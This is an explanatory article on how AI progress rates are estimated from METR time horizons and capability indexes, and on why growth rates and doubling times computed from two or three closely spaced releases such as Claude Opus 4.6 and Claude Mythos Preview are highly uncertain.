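# Forecasting AI progress after a sudden capability jump: short release intervals and misleading doubling times

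## How rates of AI progress are estimated

The rate of AI progress is how fast the measured capability of AI models rises. Researchers estimate it by testing successive models, scoring each one's results, plotting the scores against dates and measuring the slope. Investors and policymakers rely on these estimates, as do forecasters trying to predict when AI systems will complete long tasks unaided.

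The rate of progress is harder to estimate when a strong model arrives soon after its predecessor. The AI company Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026 and announced Claude Mythos Preview on April 7. Mythos Preview scored about 8 points higher on Anthropic's own capability index. Anthropic's models had previously gained roughly 15.5 points a year, so this was about six months of progress at the old pace, made in two months. These figures come from Forecasting AI Futures' blog article *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, which uses scores read off Anthropic's graph and raises the possibility that a faster trend had begun.

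A gain of eight index points in two months is equivalent to 48 points a year, about three times the old pace. That figure depends on how much capability an index point represents, the date assigned to each model and the error in each score, none of which appear in the calculation. So it helps to look first at how a single data point is placed on such a chart.

### How METR measures a time horizon

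The best-known chart of AI progress comes from METR, a nonprofit research organization in Berkeley, California. Its vertical axis shows each model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long the task takes skilled humans. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the measure, using 170 tasks. METR later expanded the set to 228.

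Most of the tasks are problems in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity that a computer can grade. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as identifying which of four files is a shell script. Writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes a person 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program that tests trading strategies.

METR measures how long each task takes by timing hired professionals, who have about five years' experience on average. It then takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. If two people succeed in one hour and four hours, the geometric mean is two hours, while the ordinary average is two and a half. When METR has no usable human time, it uses an expert's estimate. This is the case for 29% of the tasks, according to *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026).

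METR then runs the model on every task, typically six to eight times, and records each run as a success or a failure. Success rates fall as tasks get longer, though raggedly. METR summarizes the pattern with a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) has the formula, which one can rearrange as

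p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human and p is the predicted success rate. METR fits the other two numbers, h and β, for each model so that the curve matches that model's observed successes and failures as closely as possible. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the model's 50% time horizon.

The number β controls how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. For a model with an h of two hours and a β of 1, the curve gives success rates of 80% on half-hour tasks, 50% on two-hour tasks and 20% on eight-hour tasks. The model's 80% horizon is therefore half an hour, a quarter of its 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found similar ratios in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, which corresponds to a β between 0.8 and 1.

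A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long the model works. Models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success can also be far above or below 50% on a particular two-hour task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take a human between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times are those of a competent person who is new to the project, like a freelancer on the first day. An experienced member of the team would often be much faster.

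As Nguyen and Fithian stress, METR calculates the horizon from the task results alone. It uses the release date only to place the point on the chart, so a badly chosen date distorts the growth rate but not the horizon.

### Indexes built from many benchmarks

The eight points in the opening example are measured on an index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) into a single score, not in hours. The public version is the Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, from the research organization Epoch AI. Any one benchmark stops being informative once models get nearly everything on it right, and two models released years apart may have no useful test in common. The index can still compare them because it links benchmarks through models that were tested on more than one. According to Epoch AI's *Overview* of the index, it currently draws on 41 benchmarks.

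The statistics come from educational testing, where examiners need to compare students who sat different exams. Ho and colleagues adapted them to AI in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). Each model gets a capability C, each benchmark gets a difficulty D and a slope α, and the expected score of a model on a benchmark is

1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

Epoch AI fits the same S-shaped curve as METR. METR bases a task's difficulty on how long it takes humans, whereas Epoch AI infers a benchmark's difficulty from models' scores. A benchmark is hard if capable models do badly on it, and a model is capable if it does well on hard benchmarks, so the fit estimates difficulty and capability together.

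That procedure doesn't produce a natural unit, so Epoch AI sets the scale by placing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. A point on this scale can be interpreted only through the benchmark scores it corresponds to. Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks of equal difficulty, ARC-AGI and WeirdML. A model that goes from 140 to 150 on the index should rise from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI, but only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML, which has a shallower slope.

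Anthropic introduced its own version, the Anthropic ECI (AECI), in the system card, or technical report, for Claude Mythos Preview. It applies the same kind of fit to about 300 models and hundreds of mostly internal benchmarks. Few models and benchmarks link the internal results to the public ones. Anthropic warns that AECI scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's public ECI scores, and a gain of 8 points on one scale may not equal 8 points on the other.

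### From a slope to a doubling time

The earliest model in METR's original study, GPT-2 from 2019, had a 50% horizon of about two seconds. The strongest, o3 from 2025, had a horizon of 110 minutes, about 3,300 times as long. On a linear axis, all but the last few models would appear close to zero.

METR plots time horizons on a logarithmic scale, where equal distances represent equal multiples, so the step from one minute to two is as tall as the step from one hour to two. On this scale, growth by a constant percentage appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Kwa and colleagues also tried other growth patterns, and exponential growth fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than growth by a fixed number of minutes a year.

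With base-2 logarithms, the slope is the number of doublings per unit of time. If a horizon grows from two hours in January to four hours in May, it has doubled once in four months, so the slope is 0.25 doublings a month. The doubling time, which is the time a quantity takes to double at its current growth rate, is the reciprocal of the slope, in this case 1 / 0.25 = 4 months. At that rate, the horizon doubles three times a year and so grows 8-fold.

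| Doublings a month | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.14 | 7 months | 3.3-fold |
| 0.25 | 4 months | 8-fold |
| 0.33 | 3 months | 16-fold |
| 1 | 1 month | 4,096-fold |

Halving the doubling time squares the yearly growth factor, so seemingly small changes in a doubling time produce startling forecasts. After the Mythos announcement, Forecasting AI Futures worked through the bottom row as a hypothetical that its author did not think likely. By the end of 2026 in that scenario, models could do tasks that would take a human several working years.

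Each extra point on the ECI multiplies a model's odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor, so the index is already logarithmic and is plotted on a linear scale. An ECI trend is measured in points per year and has no doubling time of its own. To quote one, a forecaster must first convert points into time horizons, which assumes that the two stay correlated.

Equal steps on either scale may not be equally hard. Nguyen and Fithian reanalyzed METR's data and found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks differ surprisingly little in difficulty for AI. Raising the time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is then much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains and look identical on the chart. Gregory Lewis's *General capability* (2026) compares the ECI to IQ, where the steps from 85 to 100 and from 115 to 130 are equal only because the scoring model makes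 them so. Fast progress on either chart could partly reflect an easier stretch of the scale, which is hard to rule out from the chart alone.

### Trend lines and confidence intervals

Any two scores give a slope, so to get a rate they can defend, researchers fit a trend line to the scores of many models against their release dates. They generally include only frontier models. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines these as models with a higher horizon than any previous model, which excludes cheap, small and late releases that were not meant to set records. Anthropic applies a similar rule to the AECI and acknowledges that this leaves few points for its trend line.

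Kwa and colleagues estimated a doubling time of 207 days for frontier models, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days. The interval shows how far chance could have moved the estimate. If someone repeated the whole study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way should contain the true value. METR can't repeat the study with thousands of new task sets, so it simulates this by drawing task families, tasks and runs at random from the ones it has, allowing repeats, and recalculating the result. It does this 10,000 times and reports the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. The interval corresponds to growth of about 2.9-fold to 4.6-fold per year, which is fairly wide for a trend fitted to six years of data.

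Error bars on different charts measure different things. Anthropic's show how much a model's AECI varies across 100 refits, each using a random 80% of the benchmarks. Epoch AI reports 90% credible intervals, which should contain the true score with 90% probability if the statistical model is right. These intervals describe an AI model's position relative to the two anchor models. Neither kind of error bar covers errors that the resampling or the statistical model omits, such as a mistaken release date.

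### Three questions that a jump raises

The question "Has progress sped up?" combines three questions: how capable the new model is, how fast progress has been, and how fast it will be. Each needs different evidence, and it is possible to answer one well and another poorly.

A model's capability is estimated from its own test results, which are imprecise, often by a factor of two in either direction on METR's chart. The growth rate can be estimated much more precisely. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in the human task times. A systematic error in those times as large as the normal spread between people would move horizons by a factor of 2.3, yet the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variant. This is because making every horizon too long by the same factor shifts the whole trend line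 upward on a logarithmic scale without changing its slope. Thomas Kwa of METR wrote in January 2026 that the slope of the long-run trend mattered more than any particular model's horizon, and that it made little sense to care whether a model was 10% or 20% above the previous best.

That protection applies to long trends with shared errors. It is far weaker for the difference between two consecutive releases, where an error in either score can be as large as the gain.

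Estimates of the rate of progress also depend on the period measured. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the January 2026 update that enlarged the task set, gives a doubling time of 196 days for the years since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. People who compare a new model with "the old trend" might mean any of these, and the same model can look like a break from the trend since 2019 but ordinary against the trend since 2024.

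Any forecast of the rate of AI progress assumes that whatever produced the recent trend will continue to produce it, which a chart of past results cannot show. Going from o3's time horizon of 110 minutes to one of 167 hours, about a month of human work, requires roughly six and a half doublings. These would take about 3.7 years at 207 days per doubling, or about 19 months at 89 days. Anthropic, which had more information about Mythos Preview than anyone outside the company, reported that its trend had bent upward and added that "we do not know if this trend will continue with future models."

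## Estimating a growth rate from two or three releases

A growth rate calculated from two releases contains the errors in both scores, and dividing by a short interval magnifies them. If Anthropic's index scores for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview each had a typical error of one point, the yearly rate would have a typical error of about 8.5 points, more than half the old pace of 15.5 points a year.

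### The error of a slope

Suppose that a model's measured time horizon, on a base-2 logarithmic scale, has a standard error (the typical size of the error in an estimate) of s doublings. If errors follow a bell curve, about 95% of estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value, so an s of 0.5 puts most measured horizons within one doubling, or a factor of two, of the true horizon. An s of 0.5 is realistic for METR's chart, although one of the original study's main authors, writing for METR (2026), described wider error bars for the newest models.

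Call the two scores y₁ and y₂ and the release interval D. The slope is (y₂ − y₁)/D. If the errors in the two scores are independent, they sometimes cancel and sometimes compound, and their variances (the squares of the standard errors) add up. The gain then has a variance of 2s² and a standard error of s√2. Dividing by the interval gives

standard error of the slope = s√2 / D

Halving the time between two releases doubles the error in the growth rate estimated from them, because the error in measuring each model's capability stays the same. Models released close together also tend to be close in capability, so the measurement error is larger relative to the difference between them.

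With more than two releases, researchers usually fit the line that minimizes the squared vertical distances to the points. Each score affects the slope in proportion to how far its date lies from the average date. The standard error of the slope is s divided by the square root of Σ(tᵢ − t̄)², which is the sum of the squared distances between the dates and their average. For n evenly spaced releases over a span T, that sum is T²n(n+1)/(12(n−1)), so

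standard error of the slope = (s/T) × √(12(n−1) / (n(n+1)))

The formula is common in medicine. *Reliability of structural brain change in cognitively healthy adult samples* (Vidal-Piñeiro, Sørensen and colleagues, 2025) used it to work out how well repeated MRI scans measure the rate of change in a person's brain. It found that following people for longer helped substantially, and much more than scanning them more often in the same period.

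For two releases, the square root in the formula equals √2. For three, it is √(12 × 2 / (3 × 4)), which is also √2. A third release midway between the other two therefore doesn't make the slope more precise. Its date is the average date, so a higher or lower score moves the whole line up or down without tilting it. Nine releases cut the error by only 27% compared with two over the same span, whereas doubling the span cuts it by half.

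The middle release does give some evidence of how noisy the scores are and whether growth was steady. Two releases can't, because a straight line fits any two points perfectly. But a single deviation from the line is weak evidence of either. With so few points, a forecaster has to take s from another source, such as each model's published error bars.

Brandmaier, Lindenberger and McCormick (2024), in *Optimal two-time point longitudinal models for estimating individual-level change*, found that two measurements four years apart estimate how fast a person changes almost as precisely as yearly measurements over the same four years. An earlier simulation had suggested that two measurements were too few, but each extra measurement in that simulation also made the study a year longer, and most of the improvement came from the extra time. For a three-year study with six measurements, the best plan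 was to take three at the start and three at the end. For AI models, this suggests that testing an old model and a new one thoroughly would estimate the average growth rate more precisely than testing every release in between.

A growth rate estimated over a long span matches the current rate only if the rate has been constant. If growth sped up three months ago, a line fitted to two years of releases will barely show it. That is a good reason to look at the last two releases, but the error in a rate estimated from them can be larger than the rate itself.

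### An invented example

Suppose time horizons double every four months, a slope of 0.25 doublings a month, and s is 0.5. If two models come out two months apart, the true gain between them is half a doubling, for instance from 4 hours to about 5.7 hours.

The standard error of the slope is 0.5 × √2 / 2, or about 0.35 doublings a month, which is larger than the true slope. In 95% of such cases, the measured slope will lie between −0.44 and 0.94 doublings a month. There is about a 24% chance that it will be at least double the true slope, and the same chance that the newer model will appear worse than the older one. Nearly half of such pairs would therefore suggest a dramatic acceleration or a decline, even though the underlying trend had not changed.

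The table gives the same calculation for other numbers of releases and other spans.

| Releases | Span | 95% range of measured slopes (doublings a month) | Equivalent doubling times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 months | −0.44 to 0.94 | 1.1 months or longer, no growth, or decline |
| 3 | 2 months | −0.44 to 0.94 | 1.1 months or longer, no growth, or decline |
| 9 | 2 months | −0.26 to 0.76 | 1.3 months or longer, no growth, or decline |
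| 2 | 6 months | 0.02 to 0.48 | 2.1 to 53 months |
| 2 | 24 months | 0.19 to 0.31 | 3.2 to 5.2 months |
| 9 | 24 months | 0.21 to 0.29 | 3.4 to 4.8 months |

Even with nine releases within two months, the estimated growth rate would be negative about one time in six. Two releases 24 months apart give a usable estimate, and adding seven more between them improves it only modestly.

These figures are for a single pair picked in advance. In practice, several companies release models and people talk about the surprising ones. With five separate pairs like the one in the example, there is about a 75% chance that at least one shows double the true rate.

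The example also counts only measurement error. Some models really are better or worse than the trend for their date, perhaps because a company waited longer before releasing them. An estimate of the underlying trend needs to include that scatter in s, which widens every range in the table.

### Why doubling times behave worse than slopes

Because the doubling time is the reciprocal of the slope, equal errors in the slope produce unequal errors in the doubling time. If the true slope is 0.25 doublings a month, the doubling time is 4 months. An estimate that is too high by 0.1 gives 2.9 months, which is 1.1 months too short, while one that is too low by 0.1 gives 6.7 months, which is 2.7 months too long.

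The distortion is greatest when the slope is near zero. A slope of 0.01 doublings a month gives a doubling time of 100 months, while a slope of −0.01 gives −100 months, meaning that the horizon halves every 100 months. Both slopes describe almost no change, yet their doubling times are 200 months apart. A slope of exactly zero has no doubling time.

Brenner, Holsti and Perttala (1967), in *The study by graphical analysis of the growth of human tumours*, used chest X-rays to derive a rule of thumb for the error in a tumor's estimated doubling time. The percentage error is proportional to the doubling time divided by the length of the observation period. By this rule, the percentage error in a four-month doubling time is about 12 times larger over a two-month release interval than over a two-year record with the same number of measurements, because the doubling time is twice as long as the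 interval but only a sixth as long as the record. The rule holds only while the error is fairly small, and for very short intervals a percentage error is no longer meaningful.

A doubling time is the release interval divided by the gain in doublings. The standard way to calculate a confidence interval for such a ratio is Fieller's theorem, which *Ratios* (Franz, 2007) explains for researchers outside statistics. The interval for the doubling time is finite only if the confidence interval for the gain excludes zero. Otherwise, the doubling time could be arbitrarily long.

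When the forecaster treats the release dates as exact, the theorem reduces to taking the reciprocal of each end of the slope's interval. An interval of 0.21 to 0.29 doublings a month becomes a doubling time of 3.4 to 4.8 months. This is misleading when the slope's interval includes zero. In the invented example, a pair of releases that happens to show exactly the true slope of 0.25 has an interval of −0.44 to 0.94. The reciprocals of the ends are −2.3 and 1.1 months, but the plausible doubling times lie outside these numbers, not between them. The slope's interval covers all growth slower than a doubling in 1.1 months, no growth, and all decline slower than a halving in 2.3 months. Reporting "−2.3 to 1.1 months" would therefore exclude the correct doubling time of four months. For a pair showing this slope, the releases would have to be about five and a half months apart to rule out zero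 growth.

Averaging many doubling times is also unreliable. As Franz points out, a ratio has no mean or variance when its denominator follows a bell curve, because denominators near zero produce ratios of unlimited size. Franz also describes a theorem showing that any method whose confidence intervals are always finite can fall arbitrarily far short of its stated confidence level. Ordinary resampling has this flaw, which matters little for METR's long trends because their slopes are many standard errors above zero. But resampling could give a badly misleading interval for a doubling time estimated from two releases.

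Doctors face the same problem with prostate-specific antigen (PSA), a protein whose level in the blood can rise when prostate cancer returns after surgery. A short doubling time is a sign of a more dangerous cancer. *Estimation and Prognostic Role of Prostate-specific Antigen (PSA) Doubling Time* (Scilipoti, Callenmark et al., 2026) compared four ways of calculating it in 3,826 Swedish men whose PSA had risen again. When calculated from each man's two most recent readings, 26% of the doubling times were negative, which can result from a drop as small as 0.22 to 0.21 nanograms per milliliter. The median was 4.4 months with two readings and 8.6 months with all detectable readings.

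Most of those apparent declines were probably noise. Men with negative doubling times were only slightly less likely to die of prostate cancer than men with doubling times of 6 to 12 months. The latest PSA level predicted deaths slightly better than any of the four doubling times.

Discarding results that show no growth makes average growth look faster than it is. *EAU Biochemical Recurrence Risk Classification and PSA Kinetics*, a study of surgery for recurrent prostate cancer, sensibly calculated doubling times only for patients with at least three usable readings, taken at least four weeks apart. It also gave no doubling time to patients whose PSA was flat or falling, which is reasonable for an individual patient but biases any average of the patients who remain. In the invented example, discarding every pair that shows a decline would raise the average slope from 0.25 to 0.39 doublings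 a month, shortening the doubling time from four months to about 2.5.

It is better to report the slope and its error, and to convert them into a doubling time only when the slope's whole error interval is well above zero. A slope near zero causes no special difficulty, a negative one is easy to interpret, and slopes can be averaged. Cancer researchers call this kind of measure the specific growth rate. *MRI-Based Radiomics Reveals Cannabinoid-Associated Tumor Phenotypes in a Murine Breast Cancer Model* defines it as the natural logarithm of the ratio of two tumor volumes, divided by the time between the scans.

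### From Claude Opus 4.5 to Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 on November 24, 2025 and Claude Opus 4.6 on February 5, 2026, 73 days later. Planned Obsolescence's *Revisiting a prediction ten months early* (2026), by a member of METR's staff, puts their 50% time horizons at about 5 hours and about 12 hours. That is log₂(12/5), or 1.26, doublings in 73 days, which implies a doubling time of 73 / 1.26, or 58 days.

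METR first published a horizon of 14.5 hours for Opus 4.6, before correcting a mistake in how it fitted its curves. The original figure gives a gain of 1.54 doublings and a doubling time of about 48 days. Anyone who did the calculation in February and again in March would have seen the estimated rate of progress fall by a sixth, even though no new model had come out.

On February 20, the day METR published the 14.5-hour figure, a blog post by akimakimov (2026) in *AGI Progress Journal* compared Opus 4.6 with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released 56 days earlier, and calculated a "local doubling time" of 49 days. The same day, METR published a result for OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out on February 5, as Opus 4.6 did, and had a horizon of 390 minutes, against 394 for GPT-5.2. Comparing that model with GPT-5.2 in the same way gives horizons that halve about every ten years. The post suggests the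 two results differ because coding skill does not automatically bring longer autonomous work. That may be true, but measurement error alone could produce a gap this large. The post also concludes that the acceleration is "robust", which is hard to reconcile with its own observation that Opus 4.6 was only 1.43 standard deviations above the trend fitted to all the data, within normal variation.

The two Claude models establish little about the growth rate because their error bars are so wide. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists METR's corrected 95% intervals as 2.7 to 10.4 hours for Opus 4.5 and 5.3 to 60.6 hours for Opus 4.6. On the base-2 scale, these correspond to standard errors of about 0.5 and 0.9 doublings. When the two errors differ, the standard error of the slope is √(s₁² + s₂²) / D. For releases 2.4 months apart, this is 0.43 doublings a month.

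The measured slope is 0.53 doublings a month, with a 95% interval from −0.31 to 1.37. The shortest doubling time in that interval is about 22 days, and there is no longest because the interval includes zero growth. METR's trend since 2023, which Metavert gives as a doubling time of 129 days, corresponds to 0.24 doublings a month, well inside the interval. If progress had continued at that pace, two releases measured this imprecisely would still show a slope of at least 0.53 about one time in four.

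One weakness of this calculation is that it treats the error bars as symmetrical, although the interval for Opus 4.6 extends much further above the estimate than below it. Using only the lower half of that interval and the upper half of the Opus 4.5 interval raises the lower limit, but it is still below zero.

Despite this uncertainty, there is good reason to think Opus 4.6 is the stronger model. Planned Obsolescence reports that it solved 14 of METR's 19 software engineering tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. The author is confident that this was a major advance, but writes of the 12-hour estimate, "I don't take the specific number literally". Showing that one model is better than another is much easier than measuring how many doublings separate them. A forecaster can combine this very uncertain slope with the much more precise long-run slope.

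### Errors that two models share

The interval above overstates the uncertainty because it treats the two models' errors as independent. METR gave both models the same tasks and used the same human times for them, so the errors they share partly cancel, as they do in the long-run trend.

The formula needs one more term to allow for this. Let ρ be the correlation between the two errors, which is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always move together. Then

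standard error of the slope = √(s₁² + s₂² − 2ρs₁s₂) / D

If both errors have the same size s, this simplifies to s√(2(1 − ρ)) / D. In the invented example, a pair of releases showing the true slope could rule out zero growth only if the correlation ρ were above about 0.87.

The size of the correlation is unclear. The METR author wrote that error bars for comparisons between models are "a bit smaller" because performance is correlated. The published intervals can't be used to estimate the correlation, because METR resamples the tasks separately for each model, according to its analysis of modelling assumptions (METR, 2026). A better method would be to draw one random set of tasks, recalculate both horizons from it, record the gain and repeat this thousands of times. METR publishes its data and code, so outsiders could try it.

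Until someone does, the most useful approach is to see how much the answer depends on ρ. The results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 are below.

| Correlation between errors | 95% interval for the slope (doublings a month) | Equivalent doubling times |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.31 to 1.37 | 22 days or longer, no growth, or decline |
| 0.5 | −0.11 to 1.17 | 26 days or longer, no growth, or decline |
| 0.8 | 0.05 to 1.00 | 30 to 608 days |
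| 1 | 0.20 to 0.85 | 36 to 152 days |

A high correlation between the errors is enough to rule out zero growth but not to show an acceleration. Even perfectly correlated errors of 0.5 and 0.9 doublings cannot cancel completely, because they differ in size, so METR's 129-day trend stays inside the interval.

METR's March correction lowered the scores of both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5, so its effects on the doubling time partly cancelled. Opus 4.6 fell from 14.5 to 12.0 hours, and Opus 4.5 fell from METR's January figure of 320 minutes (5.3 hours) to 4.9 hours. The doubling time is 51 days using both scores from before the correction and 56 days using both from after it. That is a smaller change than the one from 48 to 58 days, which came from revising only one of the two scores.

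The January change of task set affected the growth estimate more. According to METR, it raised the horizon of Opus 4.5 by 11% and that of GPT-5 by 55%. Both rose, as one would expect if they shared an error, but the gain from GPT-5 to Opus 4.5 fell from 1.07 doublings to 0.58, which made any doubling time calculated from that pair 84% longer.

Shared errors cancel best on tasks where the two models perform alike, but the measured gain depends on tasks where they perform differently, and there may be few of those. When METR left out the roughly 15% of tasks that are publicly available, most models' 50% horizons changed by 5–10%, but the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of its advantage over Opus 4.5 on the public tasks came from a handful of AI research problems, including one that it solved every time and Opus 4.5 never did. Anthropic told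 METR that it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thought the scores were probably legitimate. Still, if the horizon of Opus 4.5 stays at about five hours, leaving out the public tasks changes the doubling time from 58 days to about 140.

An error can also affect the newer model's score while barely affecting the older one's. METR expects random mistakes in the human task times to inflate 50% horizons most for the strongest models, because the tasks listed as longest are disproportionately ones whose length someone overestimated. Such an error makes the gain look larger than it is, even when both models are tested on the same tasks.

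The same reasoning applies when two models' error bars overlap. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* points out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the latter came out 15 months later and was obviously more capable. The post concludes that METR's chart can show a trend over several years but not over shorter periods. Overlap by itself is weak evidence for this, since two intervals can overlap even when the difference between the models is statistically clear, especially if the two estimates share errors. Judging a gain requires a confidence interval for the difference between the two models.

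## How precisely a single new model can be measured

The newest model on METR's chart usually has the least certain time horizon, which is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50%. To estimate it, METR needs many tasks that the model usually completes and many that it usually fails. The strongest models fail very few of METR's tasks, so the test is saturated, meaning it has too few hard tasks to measure them precisely.

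### Too few long tasks

METR calculates error bars by resampling its tasks at random. A strong model fails only a few tasks, and some samples leave out most of them. With so few failures, the fitted curve of success rate against task length falls to 50% at a much greater length. Leaving out a few of the model's successes changes the estimate less, because many others remain. The error bars of strong models therefore tend to extend further up than down.

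Claude Opus 4.5 had an extremely wide interval on METR's original set of 170 tasks. Its estimated horizon was 289 minutes, and the upper end of the 95% interval was 4.4 times as high. The January 2026 update raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which cut that ratio to 2.3. The table gives the intervals, in minutes, for four models that METR measured on both sets.

| Model | Before the update | Upper end ÷ lower end | After the update | Upper end ÷ lower end |
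|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 3.4 | 60 (32–106) | 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 3.4 | 121 (74–201) | 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 4.1 | 214 (117–480) | 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 11.5 | 320 (170–729) | 4.3 |

The new tasks greatly narrowed the interval of the strongest model and hardly changed those of GPT-5 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. But Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 a week after METR published the update, and the upper bound of that model's interval, 60.6 hours, is again more than 11 times the lower bound.

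The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and used estimates for the other 26. On tasks with both an estimate and timed attempts, METR found that about 80% of estimates were within a factor of four of the true length. Among the other 20%, a task estimated at 16 hours would actually take a person less than 4 hours or more than 64.

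Running a model more times on the same tasks adds little information. Nguyen and Fithian checked how often all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome. If the runs were independent, this would happen about 60% of the time, but it happened 83% of the time. Five long tasks therefore provide little more information than five independent observations, however many times the model attempts each one. If a model can do three out of five 16-hour tasks, the 95% interval for its success rate on such tasks runs from 15% to 95%.

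METR was already short of tasks in 2025. *How to game the METR plot*, a LessWrong post by shash42 from that year, points out that the best models then had horizons between one and four hours, a range in which METR had only 14 tasks. The topics of those tasks are public, so a company could raise its model's horizon by training on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to. One reader replied that the exponential trend is also supported by six years of earlier models and by similar trends in other data. That is a good defense of the trend, but it doesn't make the newest model's score more precise.

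### How the choice of curve affects the newest score

Because so few failures constrain the curve, a strong model's estimated horizon depends heavily on the slope β. If a model completes 80% of two-hour tasks, its 50% horizon by METR's formula is 2 × 4^(1/β) hours. That is 8 hours if β is 1 and 11.3 hours if β is 0.8, and both slopes are typical of real models.

METR's calculations contained an error of this kind until March 3, 2026. The fitting procedure used regularization, which penalizes large parameter values to keep estimates from becoming extreme when data are scarce. The penalty on β made every curve slightly too flat, which tended to raise the 50% horizons of strong models and lower those of weak ones. This also made growth look slightly too fast. Correcting the mistake cut recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

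Failures on very easy tasks can flatten the curve too. A logistic curve predicts almost certain success on tasks that take a person a few seconds, so even rare failures there count heavily against a steep curve. In a March 2026 note on its statistical assumptions, METR tested this by changing Opus 4.6's results to show success on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

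The note also reports results from 11 other ways of fitting the success rates. For Opus 4.6, reasonable choices changed the 50% horizon by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of 2. Estimates for most other models varied less. Giving every model the same slope (β) best predicted results on task families left out of the fit, so estimating a separate slope for each model, as METR does, apparently adds more noise than information.

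Errors in the human task times are harder to correct. METR used SIMEX, which adds extra random error to the task times, measures how much the horizon rises, and extrapolates backward to estimate the horizon with no error. This reduced the estimated horizon of Opus 4.6 from 12 hours to 7 hours 38 minutes, though METR could not rule out a true reduction anywhere from 0% to 60%. SIMEX barely changed the horizons of models older than Opus 4.5. A simpler check, which treated every task longer than eight hours as an eight-hour task, lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10–15%.

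Most of METR's variations lowered the newest 50% horizons, but ErnestScribbler found that counting people who tried a task and failed raises the horizons by 28–47%. METR's times leave these people out, which can make a task look shorter than it is for a typical person. If the downward and upward corrections are both right, they largely cancel.

METR's March note describes the choice of tasks as a larger source of uncertainty than any of these statistical decisions. Most of the alternatives gave estimates within the published intervals, which already allow for a different draw of tasks. Those intervals do not include the uncertainty in the human times, and they became 14% wider when ErnestScribbler added it.

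### The estimate for Claude Mythos Preview

On May 8, 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart. It estimated the model's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only 5 of METR's 228 tasks are that long, and METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite".

In relative terms, this interval is narrower than the one for Opus 4.6, but that doesn't make the measurement more trustworthy. The interval comes from resampling METR's tasks, which shows how much the result depends on which tasks are in the set. Because METR had no task longer than 30 hours, resampling can't show how the model would do on 50-hour tasks.

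Several people tried to predict Mythos Preview's horizon in April, before METR published anything. Forecasting AI Futures started from 12 hours for Opus 4.6 and arrived at 87 hours. The author also thought it likely that the horizon was above 40 hours, because Anthropic had reported that the model completed two of three AI research tasks that would take an expert more than 40 hours.

A LessWrong discussion titled *Claude Mythos Preview system card* put the rise at 5.7-fold, equivalent to about 68 hours. The conversion used the model's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs that is also close to saturation. One participant had left a similar conversion unpublished because the highest achievable score is unknown but well below 100%, so the resulting horizons "could really be anything".

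*How Long Can Claude Mythos Work Alone?* (Donahue, 2026) predicted a METR horizon of 16 hours for Claude Mythos. It based the prediction on the relationship between combined benchmark scores and METR horizons in 14 recent models for which the two were closely correlated.

Dividing the 61 days between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview by the gain in doublings gives the doubling time implied by each figure.

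| Horizon of Mythos Preview | Where the figure comes from | Gain over Opus 4.6 | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8.5 hours | Low end of METR's interval | 0.7-fold | None (halves in 123 days) |
| 16 hours | METR's estimate and Donahue's prediction | 1.3-fold | 147 days |
| 40 hours | Forecasting AI Futures, likely minimum | 3.3-fold | 35 days |
| 55 hours | High end of METR's interval | 4.6-fold | 28 days |
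| 68 hours | LessWrong discussion | 5.7-fold | 24 days |
| 87 hours | Forecasting AI Futures, main calculation | 7.3-fold | 21 days |

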